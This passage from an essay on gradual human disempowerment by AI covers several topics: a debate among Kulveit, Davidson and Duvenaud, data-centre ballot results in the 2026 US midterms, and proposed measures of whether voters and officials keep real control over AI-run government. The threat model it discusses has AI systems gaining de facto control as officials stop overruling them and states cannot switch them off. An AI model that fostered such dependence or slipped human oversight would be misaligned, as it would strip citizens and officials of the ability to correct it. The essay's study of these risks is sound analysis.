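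Kulveit also asked whose orders a government's AI would follow. If it served the state as an institution, politicians might end up merely approving what it proposed. If it served the president personally, a republic would become a dictatorship, which many people would resist. Davidson asked why politicians would not foresee the first outcome and change the system's goals, and why an AI that served the state would not protect the state's people. Kulveit's comparison with the King does not answer these questions.

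However, the dispute matters less to most voters than it seems to. Davidson agrees that a state has less reason to look after citizens whose work has no economic value, and that power could then pass to a few officials and owners. He doubts only that those few would lose power too, and their keeping it would do little for voters who have no influence.

More reassuringly, Davidson argues that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. Kulveit answers a common form of this hope in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*. People who hear that workers will lose economic power reply that the state will redistribute wealth, and if told that the state may stop listening, they reply that democracy will prevent it. Each answer relies on another institution that also depends on people less than before. This is a good reason not to assume that some institution will cope, but it does not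 prove that all will fail. Duvenaud told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small share of the new wealth.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, more broadly criticises the account by Kulveit and colleagues, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely and hardly anything counteracts this. Jedlička thinks the account leaves out people organising against AI, as English textile workers did against machines in 1811, and differences between countries that would stop events from following the same path everywhere. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but they expect governments to use AI to predict and suppress it. Duvenaud adds that governments may restrict protest because unemployed people will have so much time for it. Wiblin noticed some tension in expecting people to become politically powerless while they are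 better able than ever to cause trouble.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

American voters have already started to organise against the data centres that AI depends on. In November 2026, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters across ten states backed restrictions. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between how Democrats and Republicans voted on them.

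AI mattered less in the other races, although candidates talked about it a lot. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that it came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) likewise judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) disagrees. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, but their party was doing well nearly everywhere.

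The 1 per cent does not mean that voters were content, since Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. People can vote on data centres alone in a local ballot measure, but their vote for Congress has to cover many other issues, including inflation and abortion.

Politicians seem to have noticed the opposition. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, though Abbott still lost. This supports Jedlička's view that people will push back, and is what one would expect if elections still influence AI policy.

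But a data centre is unusually easy to oppose, because residents can see it, it needs land and electricity, and local governments can often refuse it. None of these contests was about how a benefits agency should use AI. American governments also still need their citizens' work and taxes, so the midterms cannot show what would happen if they didn't.

Texas will provide a better test. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a state tax exemption for them that is approaching a projected $3.3 billion, although a US senator has no vote on Texas taxes. If neither policy changes in the next few years, the election will have had less influence than the result suggested.

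### Why turnout is a poor measure

Turnout can be a misleading measure of voters' influence. It can fall when governments have fewer choices, as it did in countries under EU intervention, but it can also be very high when voters have no choice at all. The Soviet Union reported turnout of 99.99 per cent in 1984, in an election with one approved candidate for each seat. Party workers went door to door to make sure people voted, and some people voted on behalf of relatives. In 1989, when many seats had more than one candidate for the first time in decades, reported turnout fell to about 90 per cent, even though citizens were beginning to gain some influence.

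Asking people whether they feel in control is also a weak measure of whether voting keeps its influence, because a single paragraph about AI changed the answers in an experiment by Wuttke and colleagues.

### Better measures of influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex laws are, how large a role AI plays in policymaking, and how much democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. The last is the most important and the hardest to measure. Four narrower measures would help.

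The most direct is how often policy follows a change of government. Researchers could list the changes that parties promise, including changes to automated systems, and calculate:

effect of winning = share of changes made when the party wins − share made when it loses

If a party gets 60 per cent of the policy changes it seeks when it wins an election and 20 per cent when it loses, winning adds 40 percentage points. If it gets 55 per cent when it loses, winning adds only 5. If winning added less in areas that AI systems largely run than in similar areas run by people, that would be evidence that voters were losing influence. This comparison would miss any policy that every party had given up trying to change.

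A second measure is how often officials overrule a system. The rate alone is hard to interpret, because officials who overrule 3 per cent of recommendations may have an excellent system or may not be reading the recommendations. An agency could find out which is true by planting cases with known mistakes. The low overall rate is reassuring if officials catch 70 per cent of these mistakes, but catching only 5 per cent would suggest that their review adds little.

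Appeals need a similar check. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 70 win. The success rate is 70 per cent, but appeals have corrected only 7 per cent of the mistakes. The agency could estimate the total number of wrong refusals only if trained staff also decided a random sample of claims.

A government should know how much disruption switching off an AI system would cause. A minister who knows that it would leave pensions unpaid for months has little power over the system, whatever the law allows. In April 2022, a ransomware attack forced Costa Rica to take tax and customs systems offline. Customs staff went back to paper, goods piled up, and the new president declared a national emergency. Those were ordinary computer systems, and a state that relied on AI for judgement as well as records would probably find it harder to go back to manual work. Governments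 could measure the disruption safely by running an office without its AI for a few days each year and recording the delays.

### Where central banks stop being a useful guide

Much of the best evidence about delegation concerns central banks, but an independent central bank has a narrow task. Voters who cannot change interest rates can still vote on schools, policing or immigration, and parties can compete on these issues. AI systems could influence decisions in all of these areas at once. If several departments use the same model, they may also make the same mistake.

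Central banks also act slowly. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee normally announces a decision eight times a year, which gives MPs and journalists weeks to argue about each one. An automated system can decide thousands of cases overnight, and its operators can change how it works before a parliamentary committee has arranged a hearing.

The British state owns the Bank of England, while private companies supply most advanced AI. These companies and their investors have their own interests in who wins elections. Central banks do not fund the campaigns of the politicians who oversee them, but Mills reports that Leading the Future, a political network backed by technology investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in 2025. Its groups supported candidates from both parties in the midterms.

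Treasury officials, university economists and analysts at commercial banks also still study monetary policy, even though interest-rate decisions have been delegated, and they can say when they think the Committee is wrong. If AI takes over a kind of work, there may be no human experts left in it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs they think machines will soon be able to do. The supplier might then be the only one able to judge how well a system works.
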